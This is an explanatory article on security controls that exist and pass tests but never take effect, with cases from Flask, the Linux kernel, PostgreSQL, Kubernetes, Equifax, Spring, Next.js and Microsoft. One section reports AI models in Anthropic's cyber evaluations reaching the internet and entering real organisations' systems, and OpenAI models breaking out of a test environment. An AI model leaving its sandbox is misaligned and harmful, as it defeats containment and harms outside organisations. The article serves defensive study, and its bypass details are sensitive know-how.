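# Finding Security Controls That Exist and Pass Tests but Never Execute

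## When a security control counts as working

A security control is any mechanism meant to refuse, limit or detect a harmful action in a computer system. Examples include a permission check that stops one customer from opening another customer's invoices, a cap on password guesses per minute, a filter that drops suspicious network traffic, and an alarm that goes off when someone copies a whole database. Developers review and test these controls before a release, but some controls pass every test and still do nothing during an attack. This problem now also concerns coding agents, AI systems that write, run and change code over many steps with little human input, because an agent may write both a control and the test for it.

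A security control works only if it affects the attack path, the sequence of steps in the running system by which an attacker's input reaches the action to be protected. On a website, the path might start with a browser request, pass through a traffic filter and a table that picks the right function for the requested address, and end in a database query. A control with flawless code can still be inert, meaning that it exists in code, configuration or documents but has no effect on the attack path.

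A control takes effect only if four conditions hold:

- It is active in the running system. Nobody has switched it off in a settings file, and it did not drop out when the software was built.
- It is reached on every path to the protected action.
- It examines the real evidence, meaning the identity, file or signature that ought to decide the matter, and not an empty value or a stand-in.
- Its refusal is obeyed. When the check comes back with "no", the program stops.

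One failure is enough to make a control inert on some attack path, however well it meets the other conditions.

### A login check in the wrong order

Flask, a Python framework for building websites, offers a small example of a security control that is sound but never reached. The programmer writes a function, called a view, for each page and places decorators above it. Flask's *View Decorators* defines a decorator as a function that wraps and replaces another function. It gives the full code for one called `login_required`, which builds a wrapper that looks up the current user, sends the visitor to the login page if there is none, and otherwise runs the original view. Another decorator, `route`, adds a function to Flask's table of web addresses.

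Flask tells programmers to keep `route` outermost, which means on top. Here are both orders:

```python
# protected
@app.route('/secret_page')
@login_required
def secret_page():
    return 'secret'

# not protected
@login_required
@app.route('/secret_page')
def secret_page():
    return 'secret'
```

Python applies decorators from the bottom up. In the protected version, `login_required` first replaces the view with its wrapper, and `route` then enters the wrapper in the address table. In the swapped version, `route` runs first and enters the bare view, because, as Flask-User's *View decorators* explains, it maps whatever function is below it to the address. `login_required` then builds its wrapper, and Python assigns the name `secret_page` to that wrapper, but the address table still holds the bare view. The two functions are hard to tell apart in a log because Flask's documentation advises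 programmers to copy the original function's information, including its name, onto the wrapper.

Suppose the programmer writes a test that sets up a request with nobody logged in, calls `secret_page()` and checks for a redirect to the login page. The test calls the function by name, so it reaches the wrapper, which redirects, and the test passes. But when a stranger types the address into a browser, the request goes through the table and the stranger gets the secret page. A test that requested `/secret_page` by its address, as a browser does, would have failed.

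The wrapper in this example is active and reads the right evidence, and its refusal would be enforced if a request ever reached it. The fault is in two lines above the view, so a reviewer would not find it by reading the code of `login_required`.

### Missing, wrong and weak controls

A missing control is one that nobody wrote. If the programmer had forgotten `login_required`, the stranger would have got the same page. The difference matters to the defender, because an inert control leaves evidence of safety that a missing control does not. A search for views without a login check finds the forgotten one but misses the swapped one, which also has a passing test.

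Some controls run and still let the attacker through. A page for closing accounts enforces the wrong policy if it admits any logged-in user rather than only the account's owner. A cap of ten thousand password guesses an hour enforces a sensible policy too weakly. Neither control is inert, because the page still turns away people who are not logged in and the cap still slows guessing. A rough test for an inert control is whether removing it would change the attack, and removing the swapped decorator would not.

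*CWE-693*, "Protection Mechanism Failure", makes a similar division. It is the broadest entry on the subject in CWE, a public list of software and hardware weakness types maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It separates missing mechanisms from insufficient ones and from "ignored" ones, which are in active use in the product but which the developer has not applied in some part of the code. In the terms used here, an "ignored" control can be either missing or inert. If every page needs its own decorator and a developer leaves it off a new page, the control is missing for that page. If one central login check is supposed to cover every page but does not run on a new page, the control exists for that page but is inert there. A control is inert rather than missing if some code, configuration or documentation already presents the path as protected, which can be a judgement call.

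A control can therefore work on one path and do nothing on another. MITRE's *CWE-288*, which covers ways around a login, gives the example of a product that locks users out after repeated wrong passwords in its graphical interface. Someone who guesses passwords through the programming interface never triggers the lockout. A developer who tests the lockout only in the graphical interface will conclude that it works.

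### Hard cases

Operators often run a new firewall rule in log-only mode to count false alarms before it starts blocking customers. In this mode, the rule matches a hostile request, logs it and lets it through. Whether the rule counts as working depends on the purpose the operator claims for it. It is inert if the operator claims that it blocks attacks, for example in a security questionnaire, but it may work perfectly well as a way to detect them, provided that somebody reads the log and acts on it.

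In a layered defence, a control can count as working even if it never has to refuse a request. Suppose a gateway rejects every request from a user who is not logged in, and the application behind it checks the login again. No logged-out request reaches the application's check, but the check still meets the condition about reach, because that condition covers only paths to the protected action, and a request rejected at the gateway is not on one. The application's check is idle, and it counts as a working reserve if it would refuse a logged-out request that did arrive. Normal operation gives no evidence of whether it would, because an idle check and a broken one both produce zero refusals in the logs. The difference appears when someone opens an internal address that bypasses the gateway.

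Feature flags turn a piece of code on or off without a new release, sometimes for only a fraction of users. A control behind a flag is inert wherever the flag is off. If the flag is on for a tenth of requests, the control protects only that tenth, and an attacker who can retry will soon make a request it doesn't cover. Whether a control is inert therefore depends on the configuration and the time, and tests run with the flag on don't show how a live system behaves with it off. An inert control may do no harm if the team knows it hasn't launched yet, but it does harm when someone relies on it.

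### Checks that pass without checking

A failure of the evidence condition is easy to overlook because the check still runs and reports a result. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026, Definition 1) calls this failure a vacuous pass, in which a verifier accepts something even though a comparison it was supposed to make was absent, was bypassed, or never actually examined its subject. The term also fits any test or build step that reports success without examining anything.

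Hill, an independent researcher, built a program that verifies bundles of evidence by recomputing their headline numbers from the files inside. Giulio D'Erme, an outside engineer, gave it a bundle that declared 9,999 verdicts where the evidence held 3, and replaced the evidence file with the four characters `null`. With no data to recompute from, the program found no mismatch and printed a pass. In another of Hill's examples, a build step searched the output of a test run for the word "Tests", which appears in the final tally whether the tests pass or fail.

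The idea predates the name. In model checking, where a program tests a formal description of a system against a list of required properties, a property such as "every request eventually gets an answer" is true of a system that never receives requests. Hill cites Beer and colleagues, who reported from hardware verification at IBM that about 20% of formulas in first runs were true in this empty way, and that each time the cause was a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. Hill notes that the formal notion and the vacuous pass differ in mechanism. In both cases, a positive answer needs its own check, because "nothing bad was found" is informative only if the detector can find something.

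A vacuous pass is easy to confuse with failing open. A control fails open if it allows an action when it cannot reach a verdict, for instance because the server that holds the permissions does not respond. It fails closed if it blocks the action instead. Failing open can be a deliberate choice. MITRE's *CWE-636* attributes it to a wish to "fail functional" and so keep administration and support costs down. But it becomes dangerous when an attacker can cause the error. MITRE's example is a network switch, which normally sends each message only to its addressee. If an attacker overfills the switch's table with false addresses, it may start broadcasting traffic to everyone, which lets the attacker eavesdrop.

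In a vacuous pass, by contrast, the control may register no error, and then a rule that errors must lead to refusal does not apply. Hill learned after merging D'Erme's fix that "constraining how a check fails does not constrain whether it runs". Bundles with a broken check were now refused, but a forger could still pass by deleting the check from the bundle's own list.

The obvious countermeasure is a negative test, which sends something forbidden and expects a refusal. A positive test, such as one that checks that a logged-in user can open the page, passes even when the login check does nothing. But negative tests can also pass wrongly. The Flask test above was a negative test, and it passed because it used an entry point that no attacker uses. A negative test that accepts any error as a refusal will also pass if the address contains a typo and the server answers "page not found". Hill describes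 a similar case, in which a series of trials scored every abnormal exit of the program as a correct refusal.

### Why vulnerability labels give no count

CVE, the public list of numbered vulnerabilities in particular products, might have shown how common inert controls are. Analysts label CVE records with weakness types from CWE and, under MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance*, are meant to choose the type that describes the underlying cause. CWE 5.0, released on 28 October 2026 according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), has 956 weakness types, so it seems reasonable to hope that one of them fits inert controls well.

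MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) has only partial matches for this problem. CWE-733 covers protective code that a compiler removes to make a program faster, so that the control is in the source code but not in the program that runs. It doesn't cover a control that an administrator has switched off. CWE-288 covers ways around login checks, but not other checks. CWE-636 covers controls that fail open by design. CWE-252, "Unchecked Return Value", covers refusals that a program ignores. Its security example is a program that asks the operating system to take away its special privileges, ignores the answer, and keeps running with full privileges when the request fails. Many of the entry's other examples are ordinary bugs, such as failing to notice that the computer has run out of memory.

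Adding up the CVE records under these labels would therefore mix inert controls with much else. CWE-693 covers missing, insufficient and ignored mechanisms. MITRE discourages its use for real vulnerabilities because it is so general, but analysts use it anyway. GCVE's *CWE-693 Protection Mechanism Failure*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 1,377 records, while Radical Notion's *CWE-733* page counts five. That gap probably reflects the breadth of the labels more than anything about software. CWE-288 is classified under an entry for *missing* authentication, so a login check that attackers bypass ends up in the same family as one that nobody wrote.

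Labels also tend to name consequences instead of causes. MITRE lists a case in which a program ignored the results of its own policy-enforcement functions, and describes it as a chain that begins with CWE-252 and ends with CWE-862, missing authorization. An analyst who records only CWE-862 classifies the control as missing when it was present but had no effect. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026), an audit of the labels in the US National Vulnerability Database, reports 434 labels manually confirmed to be wrong. It notes that a phrase like "bypass authentication" in a CVE record often describes what the attacker gains, while the label should identify the weakness that made it possible.

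Better labels would still leave out flaws that never received a CVE record. MITRE noted in 2008 that design flaws such as failing open are rarely made public because they are hard to fix. Its entry on protection mechanism failures still includes a note that nobody has studied them comprehensively. A swapped decorator on one company's own website would normally get no CVE number, even if the company noticed and corrected the two lines.

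## Controls lost between the source code and the running system

A control can appear in the source code, the settings or the purchase order and still be missing from the running system. A compiler may delete it, an administrator may define it in a system where nothing enforces it, or it may work for a year and then stop.

### Checks that the compiler deletes

A compiler translates source code into the instructions that a processor runs. Most compilers also optimize, rearranging and deleting code to make the program faster. An optimizer may delete a statement if the deletion cannot change what the program does. The standard for C, the language of most operating-system kernels, gives some operations no meaning, such as adding to a signed integer until it overflows, or reading memory through a null pointer (a variable that should hold a memory address but holds zero). Programmers call these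 operations undefined behaviour, and a compiler may assume that they never happen when deciding what to delete.

In 2009 this assumption removed a check from the Linux kernel. Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems*, trace the removal in the driver for a virtual network device called tun. In simplified form, the code looks like this:

```c
/* tun points to the device's data, or is null */
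sk = tun->sk;
if (!tun)              /* the control */
    return POLLERR;
/* ... the kernel then writes to a place it finds through tun */
```

The `if` statement is the control. It should return an error when `tun` is null, before the program writes anything. It disappears as follows:

1. The second line reads the field `sk` through the pointer `tun`. If `tun` is null, this read is undefined behaviour.
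2. The compiler, gcc, may therefore assume that `tun` is not null from this line on.
3. Under that assumption, the condition `!tun` ("tun is null") is always false.
4. An `if` whose condition is always false does nothing, so gcc deletes it, and the compiled kernel goes straight on to the write.

A null `tun` normally does limited damage. The kernel blocks access to the memory page at address zero, so the read on the second line fails and the kernel ends the process. But if an attacker has found a way to make that page accessible, the read succeeds, and only the deleted check would have prevented the write.

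The flaw first looked like an ordinary crash. *PROBLEM* (Miller, 2009), sent to the kernel mailing lists on 6 July, was a reply to a patch for a null-pointer error in the driver. Eleven days later, The Register (2009) reported that Brad Spengler, a security researcher, had written an exploit that took over the machine. The damage was probably small, since only one vendor had shipped an affected kernel, in a test version of Red Hat Enterprise Linux. The Register wrote that the source code "correctly checks" the pointer. The check actually comes one line too late, but most reviewers would have concluded the same from the source, and the exploit showed that the compiled kernel was different.

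The public record of the flaw, CVE-2009-1897, hardly shows that a control went missing. INCIBE's *CVE-2009-1897* (2009), the entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, mentions that the flaw depends on building the kernel without a gcc option that keeps null checks. But it labels the flaw CWE-119, for buffer errors, rather than CWE-733, for protective code that a compiler removes. Spengler thought the missing option deserved the CVE, since the problem was not confined to one driver. Sabin (2009), in *Linux 2.6.30+/SELinux/RHEL5 test kernel 0day, exploiting the unexploitable*, replied by asking why gcc doesn't issue a warning if it can work out that a null check is useless.

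### How common compiler-deleted checks are

Wang and colleagues at MIT built a tool called STACK that gives roughly the warning Sabin wanted. They call code "unstable" if undefined behaviour is the only reason a compiler may discard it. STACK runs an optimizer over a program twice, first without the assumption that undefined behaviour never happens and then with it. It reports code that disappears only in the second run, since the assumption must have caused the removal, and ignores ordinary dead code, which disappears in both.

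The group ran STACK on kernels, databases, security libraries and other systems software between July 2012 and March 2013. Developers confirmed and fixed 160 new bugs it found. The group also ran it on the archive of Debian, a Linux distribution, where it found unstable code in 3,471 (about 40%) of the 8,575 packages that contained C or C++.

STACK reports code that a compiler would be allowed to discard, but that code may be trivial or the compilers in use may keep it, so the 40% figure doesn't mean that 40% of packages had an inert security control. The group read all 68 reports for the PostgreSQL database. Nine were bugs that the developers fixed after seeing how to crash the server. In 29 cases, commercial compilers from Intel and PathScale already discarded the check. Another 26 were "time bombs", which none of the compilers the group had tried removed yet, and four were harmless redundancies.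 The same PostgreSQL source could therefore produce a program with or without a check, depending on who built it and with which compiler.

Whether a check survives compilation also depends on the compiler version. Wang and colleagues tried six typical sanity checks on 12 C/C++ compilers and on several older versions of two of them. A gcc release from 2001 discarded one of the six, and a release from 2013 discarded five. A compiler upgrade can therefore remove a check that has worked for years, with no source change for a reviewer to see. Most of the deletions happened at the optimization level that projects commonly use for release builds, so a team that tests an unoptimized build may be testing a check that is missing from the release. A few compilers discarded checks even at their lowest optimization level.

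Testing on the wrong hardware can also mislead. PostgreSQL had an overflow check after the division it was meant to guard. The developers tried the dangerous division in 2006 and concluded that it "seemed OK". Wang and colleagues believe they used a 32-bit machine, where a library function did the division and returned a harmless value. On 64-bit Intel-type processors, the division stops the program, so the server crashed before it reached the check. Automated testing can also miss a check that never runs. KLEE, a program that generates test cases, treated signed overflow as wrapping around to a negative number, as many programmers expect. It could therefore report that an overflow check caught a bad value even though gcc had removed that check.

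In *Silent Bugs Matter*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2023) looked for security bugs introduced by compilers that people had already run into. They counted a bug only if the program was safe without optimization and the compiler had broken no rule of the language. They started with 10,777 reports to the bug trackers of gcc and Clang, the two most popular C compilers, and nearly a million Linux change records. They filtered these to 4,827 candidates, spent about 1,500 person-hours examining them, and found 122 bugs of 48 types. In 60 of the 122, the compiler had deleted security-related code.

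That 60 includes deleted memory operations as well as deleted checks, and many of the deleted checks guarded against crashes or endless loops. In 9.8% of the 122 bugs, the impact was a bypassed security check. The sample includes only bugs that someone noticed, reported and described in words the search could find, so it can't give a rate for software in general. It does show that the 2009 case was not the only one. The paper also cites a team that escaped the Chrome browser's sandbox at a 2020 hacking contest, starting from a null check that the compiler had removed.

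Some lost controls erase sensitive data rather than check anything. Linux's random-number code used to overwrite a sensitive value in memory after using it, so that an attacker who later read the memory would not find it. The program never read the overwritten memory again, so gcc could treat the overwrite as unnecessary and remove it. The kernel developers switched to an erasing function meant to survive optimization, but they later had to patch it twice, once because of a new gcc optimization and once for Clang.

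Programmers have difficulty catching this themselves. Xu and colleagues surveyed 62 people, mostly C programmers, researchers and graduate students. About 90% knew of undefined behaviour, but only 48% knew that compilers assume it never happens. Compiler warnings were not much help either. Of the undefined-behaviour bugs that the researchers could reproduce, the usual warning option caught 20% with gcc and 27% with Clang. Turning optimization off dealt with 79% of them with gcc and 93% with Clang, but benchmark programs then took roughly three times as long to run.

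Compilers can optimize code without making it less safe. According to *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (2026), Swift and Rust insert checks on array accesses and keep them in optimized builds. The paper's optimizer deletes such a check only after proving that it can never fail, so the program stays as safe as before. However, Rust checks arithmetic for overflow only in builds that enable those checks.

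### A protection that the compiler adds in the wrong place

Compilers also add their own controls, which can be incomplete. With gcc's `-fstack-protector` option, each protected function places a known value, called a canary, in memory between its local variables and the saved registers that determine where the program goes next. An attacker who writes past the end of a variable to reach the saved registers has to overwrite the canary first. The function checks the canary before it returns and stops the program if the value has changed.

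On 64-bit Arm processors, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2023-4039 gcc*, the option did not protect the saved registers from overflows in local variables whose size is set at run time. gcc stored these variables apart from ordinary ones, in a place where an overflow could reach the registers without changing the canary, so the function's check still passed. The fault affected all gcc releases.

Developers who had turned the option on had good reason to think it protected them, since gcc accepted it and it did protect fixed-size variables. Finding the gap required examining how the compiler laid out memory on that particular processor. Outside researchers reported it in 2023. NVD's *CVE-2023-4039 Detail* marks the record as disputed, and OpenCVE records the gcc project's position that this is a missed hardening bug and not a vulnerability by itself. That is fair in that an attacker still needs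 an overflow to exploit, but developers use canaries to guard against overflows, and this one did not protect dynamically sized variables.

### Settings that nothing enforces

Configuration can hold a control that the software stores, displays and ignores. PostgreSQL lets an administrator attach policies to a table so that each user sees only certain rows. A company that wants customers to see only their own invoices might write this:

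```sql
CREATE POLICY own_invoices ON invoices
    USING (customer = current_user);

ALTER TABLE invoices ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
```

The first statement creates the policy and the second turns on row security for the table. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, a table can have policies while row security is disabled, and the database then ignores them. If an administrator forgets the second statement, `own_invoices` still appears in the database's list of policies, but every user with permission to read the table can read every row.

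Forgetting the first statement instead leaves row security on with no policy, so PostgreSQL shows ordinary users no rows. This mistake is usually noticed quickly because users report missing data more readily than they report seeing too much.

A developer can easily miss the fault in testing. Logging in as a customer and seeing the right invoices doesn't show that the policies work, because the application may be selecting those rows itself. A useful test is to log in as one customer and query the database for another's invoices. This has to be done through an ordinary database account, because superusers, and normally the table's owner, bypass the policies even when row security is on. A quicker check is to read the table's row-security flag in PostgreSQL's system catalogue. The same kind of mistake has turned up in applications built with AI tools.

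Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, can also accept a rule without applying it. An administrator can write a network policy that allows, for example, only the web server to connect to the database. Kubernetes stores the policy but relies on a separate network plugin to enforce it, and not every plugin can. Without one that can, the policy has no effect, according to the Kubernetes documentation. The command that creates the policy still succeeds, and the policy appears in listings like any other. A good check, included in the documentation's tutorial, is to try a connection that the policy forbids and see whether it times out.

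The PostgreSQL and Kubernetes examples are documented behaviour, not incidents, so they don't show how many systems are in this state. In a Windows case from 2017, a setting was wrong on real machines. Address-space layout randomization loads a program at an unpredictable place in memory, so an attacker cannot know in advance where its code is. Developers opt in when they build a program, and Windows has a system-wide setting that forces it on programs whose developers didn't.

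In November 2017 CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published advisory VU#817544 about that setting. From Windows 8 on, the forced setting moved programs in memory but relied on a second setting, called bottom-up randomization, to make the new location random. Two Microsoft security tools let administrators turn on the first without the second. Windows then moved each such program to the same address after every restart, and even on different computers, so an attacker needed only to learn that address.

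Administrators could check the settings window, but in the newer of the two tools it showed bottom-up randomization as on by default when the underlying value was not set. Will Dormann, then an analyst at CERT/CC, noticed the problem by restarting machines and comparing where one old program loaded in memory on Windows 7 and Windows 10. Microsoft replied that forced randomization was working as designed and that programs already built for randomization were unaffected, but it accepted that the settings window had a fault.

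### Controls that stop working after installation

A control can also be built and configured correctly at first and fail later. Equifax, a US credit bureau, lost data on about 148 million people in 2017. It had a device that decrypted network traffic and inspected it for signs of attack, which required a valid digital certificate. When the certificate expired, the inspection failed open, meaning that encrypted traffic kept flowing through the network without being inspected.

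Two official accounts from 2018 differ on how long this lasted. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, reported that the certificate had expired about ten months before the breach. The majority staff of the House oversight committee reported that the device had been inactive for 19 months. The GAO's figure runs to the start of the theft in mid-May 2017 and the committee's to the certificate's renewal on 29 July 2017, which explains part of the gap. But the GAO's figure implies that the certificate expired around July 2016, and the committee's implies the start of 2016, which leaves about half a year unexplained. On either account, the device inspected no encrypted traffic during the roughly eleven weeks of the theft.

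Equifax had installed the device, but it inspected nothing and so raised no alarms, which made it look much like a working device on a quiet network. Staff saw the suspicious traffic only after they renewed the certificate, and then almost immediately. The House committee's staff also found that 79 certificates for monitoring business-critical domains had expired, which suggests that nobody was reliably checking whether the inspection worked.

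Microsoft's driver blocklist went out of date less visibly. A driver is a program that connects hardware to the operating system and runs with very high privileges. Attackers sometimes install a genuine but flawed driver to exploit it, so Microsoft keeps a list of drivers that Windows should refuse to load. Microsoft told customers that Windows applied the list on machines with a protection called memory integrity. In 2022 Dormann, by then at the security firm Analygence, loaded a driver from the published list on a machine with memory integrity switched on. That October, Ars Technica reported that the copy of the list on Windows 10 machines dated from 2019.

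The blocking mechanism still refused the drivers on the old list, but it didn't block any that Microsoft had added to it since. Users could see that memory integrity was on, and Microsoft's web page showed a current list, but neither showed which list their own computer was using. Microsoft acknowledged a problem in how it delivered updates. According to its support notes, new lists had been arriving only with full releases of Windows, and an update in October 2022 gave older versions the same list as newer ones. Dormann's test needed only one forbidden driver and one ordinary computer, which is a strong argument for testing live controls periodically.

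### An isolated test environment with internet access

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic found that it had relied on network isolation that wasn't there. To measure how well its Claude models can attack computers, Anthropic gives them hacking exercises in closed environments, some built by a partner firm, Irregular. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models' instructions stated they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet and neither company knew.

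The sentence in the instructions blocked nothing. Isolation depended on the network configuration, and Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on that single layer. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with its partner. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the access as "unintentionally made available" and adds that some realistic exercises need controlled internet access. This may help explain why the mistake persisted, since an open connection is not a fault in every exercise.

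Anthropic found the problem only because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its test runs for signs of internet access. Within a day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which models had reached the internet and entered real organisations' systems. The two organisations that Anthropic was initially able to reach had not noticed anything.

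Irregular gives a plausible reason why nobody had spotted it sooner. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs were full of attacks because the models had been told to attack. In nearly every run the models stayed inside the simulation, and those runs looked the same as they would have with the connection closed.

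Anthropic reported in September that its first search had missed a set of transcripts from environments with internet access. Staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January. So the isolation had been failing in at least some exercises for about six months before anyone knew. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. But transcripts can only reveal an open connection if a model used it or tried to, so this search could not find exercises where the connection was open but no model tried to use it.

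The direct way to find such a connection is to test for it from inside before the exercise starts. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to get out before the real runs begin, under close supervision and with no internet access. Their instructions should forbid the model to use the internet instead of telling it there is no access.

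## Checks that some requests never reach

A control can be active and correct while some requests still reach the protected action without passing through it. The swapped Flask decorator caused this on a single page, but software that many companies share can have the same problem. Spring never attached the check to some methods. Outsiders could make Next.js skip it. Developers at Microsoft assumed that a shared library was performing the check.

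### Annotations that Spring did not find

Spring Security is the access-control library for Spring, a popular Java framework. A programmer can restrict a method (a function that belongs to a class) by writing an annotation above it, such as `@PreAuthorize("hasRole('ADMIN')")`. The annotation blocks nothing by itself. According to Spring's *Method Security*, the programmer must first turn the feature on with another annotation, `@EnableMethodSecurity`. Spring then puts a wrapper, called a proxy, between callers and the restricted method. On each call, the proxy checks whether the current user meets the condition, then either runs the method or raises an "access denied" error.

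Spring has to find an annotation before it can act on it. It looks on the method itself and then on the methods that this one implements or overrides elsewhere in the program. In September 2025, Spring's *CVE-2025-41248* (2025) and its companion for the core framework, Spring's *CVE-2025-41249* (2025), disclosed that this search could miss annotations on generic types. A generic type leaves a placeholder that other code fills in later. This example has the same structure as the one in Spring's bug report:

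```java
interface Store<K, T> {
    @PreAuthorize("hasRole('ADMIN')")
    void replace(K id, T item);
}

abstract class BaseStore<T> implements Store<Long, T> {
    public void replace(Long id, T item) { /* writes to database */ }
}

class InvoiceStore extends BaseStore<Invoice> { }
```

`Store` says that only administrators may replace an item. `BaseStore` contains the working code and fills in `K` but not `T`, and `InvoiceStore` fills in `T`. Most programmers would expect the restriction to cover invoices. The search lost it as follows:

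1. `InvoiceStore` has no `replace` of its own, so Spring starts from the version in `BaseStore`. In compiled Java, this version takes a `Long` and an `Object`, the general type that stands in for an open placeholder.
2. It has no annotation, so Spring moves on to `replace` in `Store`, which has one.
3. Spring compares the parameter types to make sure that the first method really implements the second. The two `Long` types match. For the other parameter, Spring's code looks up what `T` stands for and gets `null`, because `BaseStore` leaves `T` open.
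4. `null` is not `Object`, so Spring treats the two methods as unrelated and ignores the annotation.

Spring Security then treated the method as unrestricted, according to *CVE-2025-41248*, an entry in the security company Miggo's vulnerability database. No error appeared because a search that missed a security annotation gave the same result as a search of a method that had none. Most methods in a program have none, and Spring is right to leave them alone.

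Spring's *Find annotation on overridden method in type hierarchy with unresolved generics* fixes this by changing one word in each of two places, so that an open placeholder counts as `Object` and the types match. Programmers who couldn't upgrade could declare each secured method in the class that the program uses, here `InvoiceStore`.

The underlying bug was probably about six years old. In the source code of *AnnotationsScanner*, Webb and Brannen date this part of the search to Spring 5.2, which came out in 2019, and according to the core framework's advisory, old, unsupported versions also have the flaw. The security bypass may be much newer than the bug, because the Spring Security advisory lists only versions 6.4 and 6.5, and 6.4 came out in November 2024.

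Spring's developers had long known that generics could make annotations disappear. Spring's *A Bridge Too Far* (2007) describes annotations that Java failed to copy to the extra methods its compiler creates for generic types. Rued (2017) reported another variant in *Annotations on generic interface methods not found by AnnotationUtils*. In March 2025, Spring's *CVE-2025-22223* (2025) announced a bypass so similar to September's that the two advisories have the same title. Two people had independently found the March bypass, and Spring credits a third, Avgustin Marinov, with reporting the September one. In *Annotations on overridden methods not found in type hierarchy with unresolved generics*, the Spring developer sbrannen acknowledges two earlier fixes for similar issues. Each fix seems to have covered the reported class structures but missed others.

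Spring's own tests had the same gap. They included a generic superclass, but not this arrangement with an open placeholder, and nearly all of the roughly 200 lines in the repair are new tests for it. An application's tests could have caught the flaw by following Spring's documentation, which recommends calling a restricted method as a user with the wrong role and expecting a denial. For `InvoiceStore`, that test would have failed because the call was not denied. But a team that tested only a few annotated methods and trusted the annotation everywhere else would have seen only passes. A tool that searches source code for unguarded paths could also miss the flaw, because the annotation is in the source.

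An upgrade can stop access rules from running even if nobody has edited them, as two Spring flaws from 2026 show. Some Spring applications keep their access rules in a settings file, where a rule can name a "servlet path", the first part of a web address. According to Spring's *CVE-2026-22754* (2026), versions 7.0.0 to 7.0.4 left that part out when matching requests to rules, so the rules did not run. Version 6 and earlier did not have the flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22753* (2026) describes a related fault in version 7, in which a whole group of security filters could fail to match the requests it was meant to cover.

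### An internal marker that outsiders could send

Next.js is a framework for building websites, maintained by the company Vercel. It lets programmers write middleware, code that runs on each request before the framework picks a page. Many sites use middleware to turn away visitors who are not logged in. (Middleware that a developer or a coding agent writes but never connects to the site fails more simply, because it runs on nothing.)

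Middleware sometimes requests data from its own site, which can create a loop because the request triggers the middleware, which then sends the request again. Vercel's *Postmortem on Next.js Middleware bypass* (2025) explains that Next.js prevented this with an internal header, a named line of extra information in a web request. If the header showed that the middleware had already run, the part of Next.js that picks the page did not run it again.

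This was safe only if nobody but Next.js set the header. Anyone who sends a web request can choose its headers, and Next.js did not check where this one came from. An outsider could therefore add the header and skip the middleware, including any login check in it. Next.js' *CVE-2025-29927* (2025) says the flaw affected sites that relied on middleware for security and did not check again later in the application.

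Security researchers Rachid Allam and Yassir Alam reported the flaw on 27 February 2025. Their first message covered only an old version, so Vercel gave it low priority. Two days later they wrote that newer versions had the problem too, but the Next.js team did not confirm it until 14 March. Vercel released the first patches on 17 and 18 March. DIVD, a Dutch group that warns organisations about vulnerabilities, lists affected releases in every major version from 11 to 15, so the flaw had existed for roughly three years.

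Normal tests could not have found this flaw, however carefully a team wrote them. Requesting a private page by its real address without logging in would have caught the swapped Flask decorator. Here, that test passes because the middleware runs and redirects the tester to the login page. To expose the flaw, the tester would have had to add the internal header, which Vercel had not documented.

The result also depended on where the site ran. Vercel's hosting service picks pages in a separate system, which made its customers "incidentally invulnerable", as Vercel put it. Sites on Netlify and Cloudflare Workers were safe for the same reason. A company that tested the attack on a Vercel-hosted copy of its site would not have learned whether the same code was vulnerable on its own servers.

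The first fix made the header harder to fake. Each Next.js server generated a random value, attached it to its internal requests, and removed the header from any request without the right value. But Vercel's *CVE-2025-30218* reports that the middleware also sent this value with its requests to other companies' servers. Whoever ran one of those servers could have used the value to forge the header again. Vercel rated this low severity because an attacker would need control of such a server, and it sped up an existing plan to remove the loop prevention.

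Another bypass of Next.js middleware followed in May 2026. A Next.js page can have other addresses besides the one shown in the browser, which the framework uses to fetch parts of the page in advance. Programmers can write rules that limit middleware to certain addresses. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-44575* (2026), some of the extra addresses for a protected page did not match the rule meant to cover it, so a visitor could get the content without the check. This is closer to the Spring failure than to the 2025 bypass, because Next.js had attached the check to one route to the page but not to another.

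According to Corgea's *Next.js has a Middleware / Proxy bypass in App Router applications*, the fix was to include the extra addresses automatically when Next.js builds its matching rules. But according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-45109* (2026), the fix did not apply to middleware files written in TypeScript in projects that used a build tool called Turbopack, so a team with that setup could have installed the first patch and still been vulnerable. Both entries belong to a release in which Vercel dealt with 13 advisories, including another bypass through the addresses of a site's default language.

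### A validation that developers thought a library performed

In May and June 2023, a hacking group called Storm-0558 broke into the Microsoft-hosted email of 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that investigators link the group to the Chinese government.

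Microsoft's services recognize a logged-in user by a token, a small digital document signed with a secret key. Microsoft uses one set of keys for consumer accounts and another for business and government accounts. A service that receives a token therefore has to check both that the signature is genuine and that the key is the right kind for the account. Storm-0558 had somehow obtained a consumer key from 2016, so it could make tokens with genuine signatures, and only the check on the kind of key could have kept them out of business email.

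Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why the mail service lacked this check. In September 2018, Microsoft began listing both sets of keys in one place for applications that served both kinds of customer. It documented which keys were valid for which accounts, but did not extend its signature-checking library to check the kind of key. When the mail service switched to the combined list in 2022, its developers assumed that the library did all the validation and added no checks of their own. From then on, the service accepted consumer tokens for business mailboxes.

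The control was technically missing, because neither the library's developers nor the mail team had written it. But the mail code called a validation function and the documentation required the check, so a reviewer could easily have thought the path was protected.

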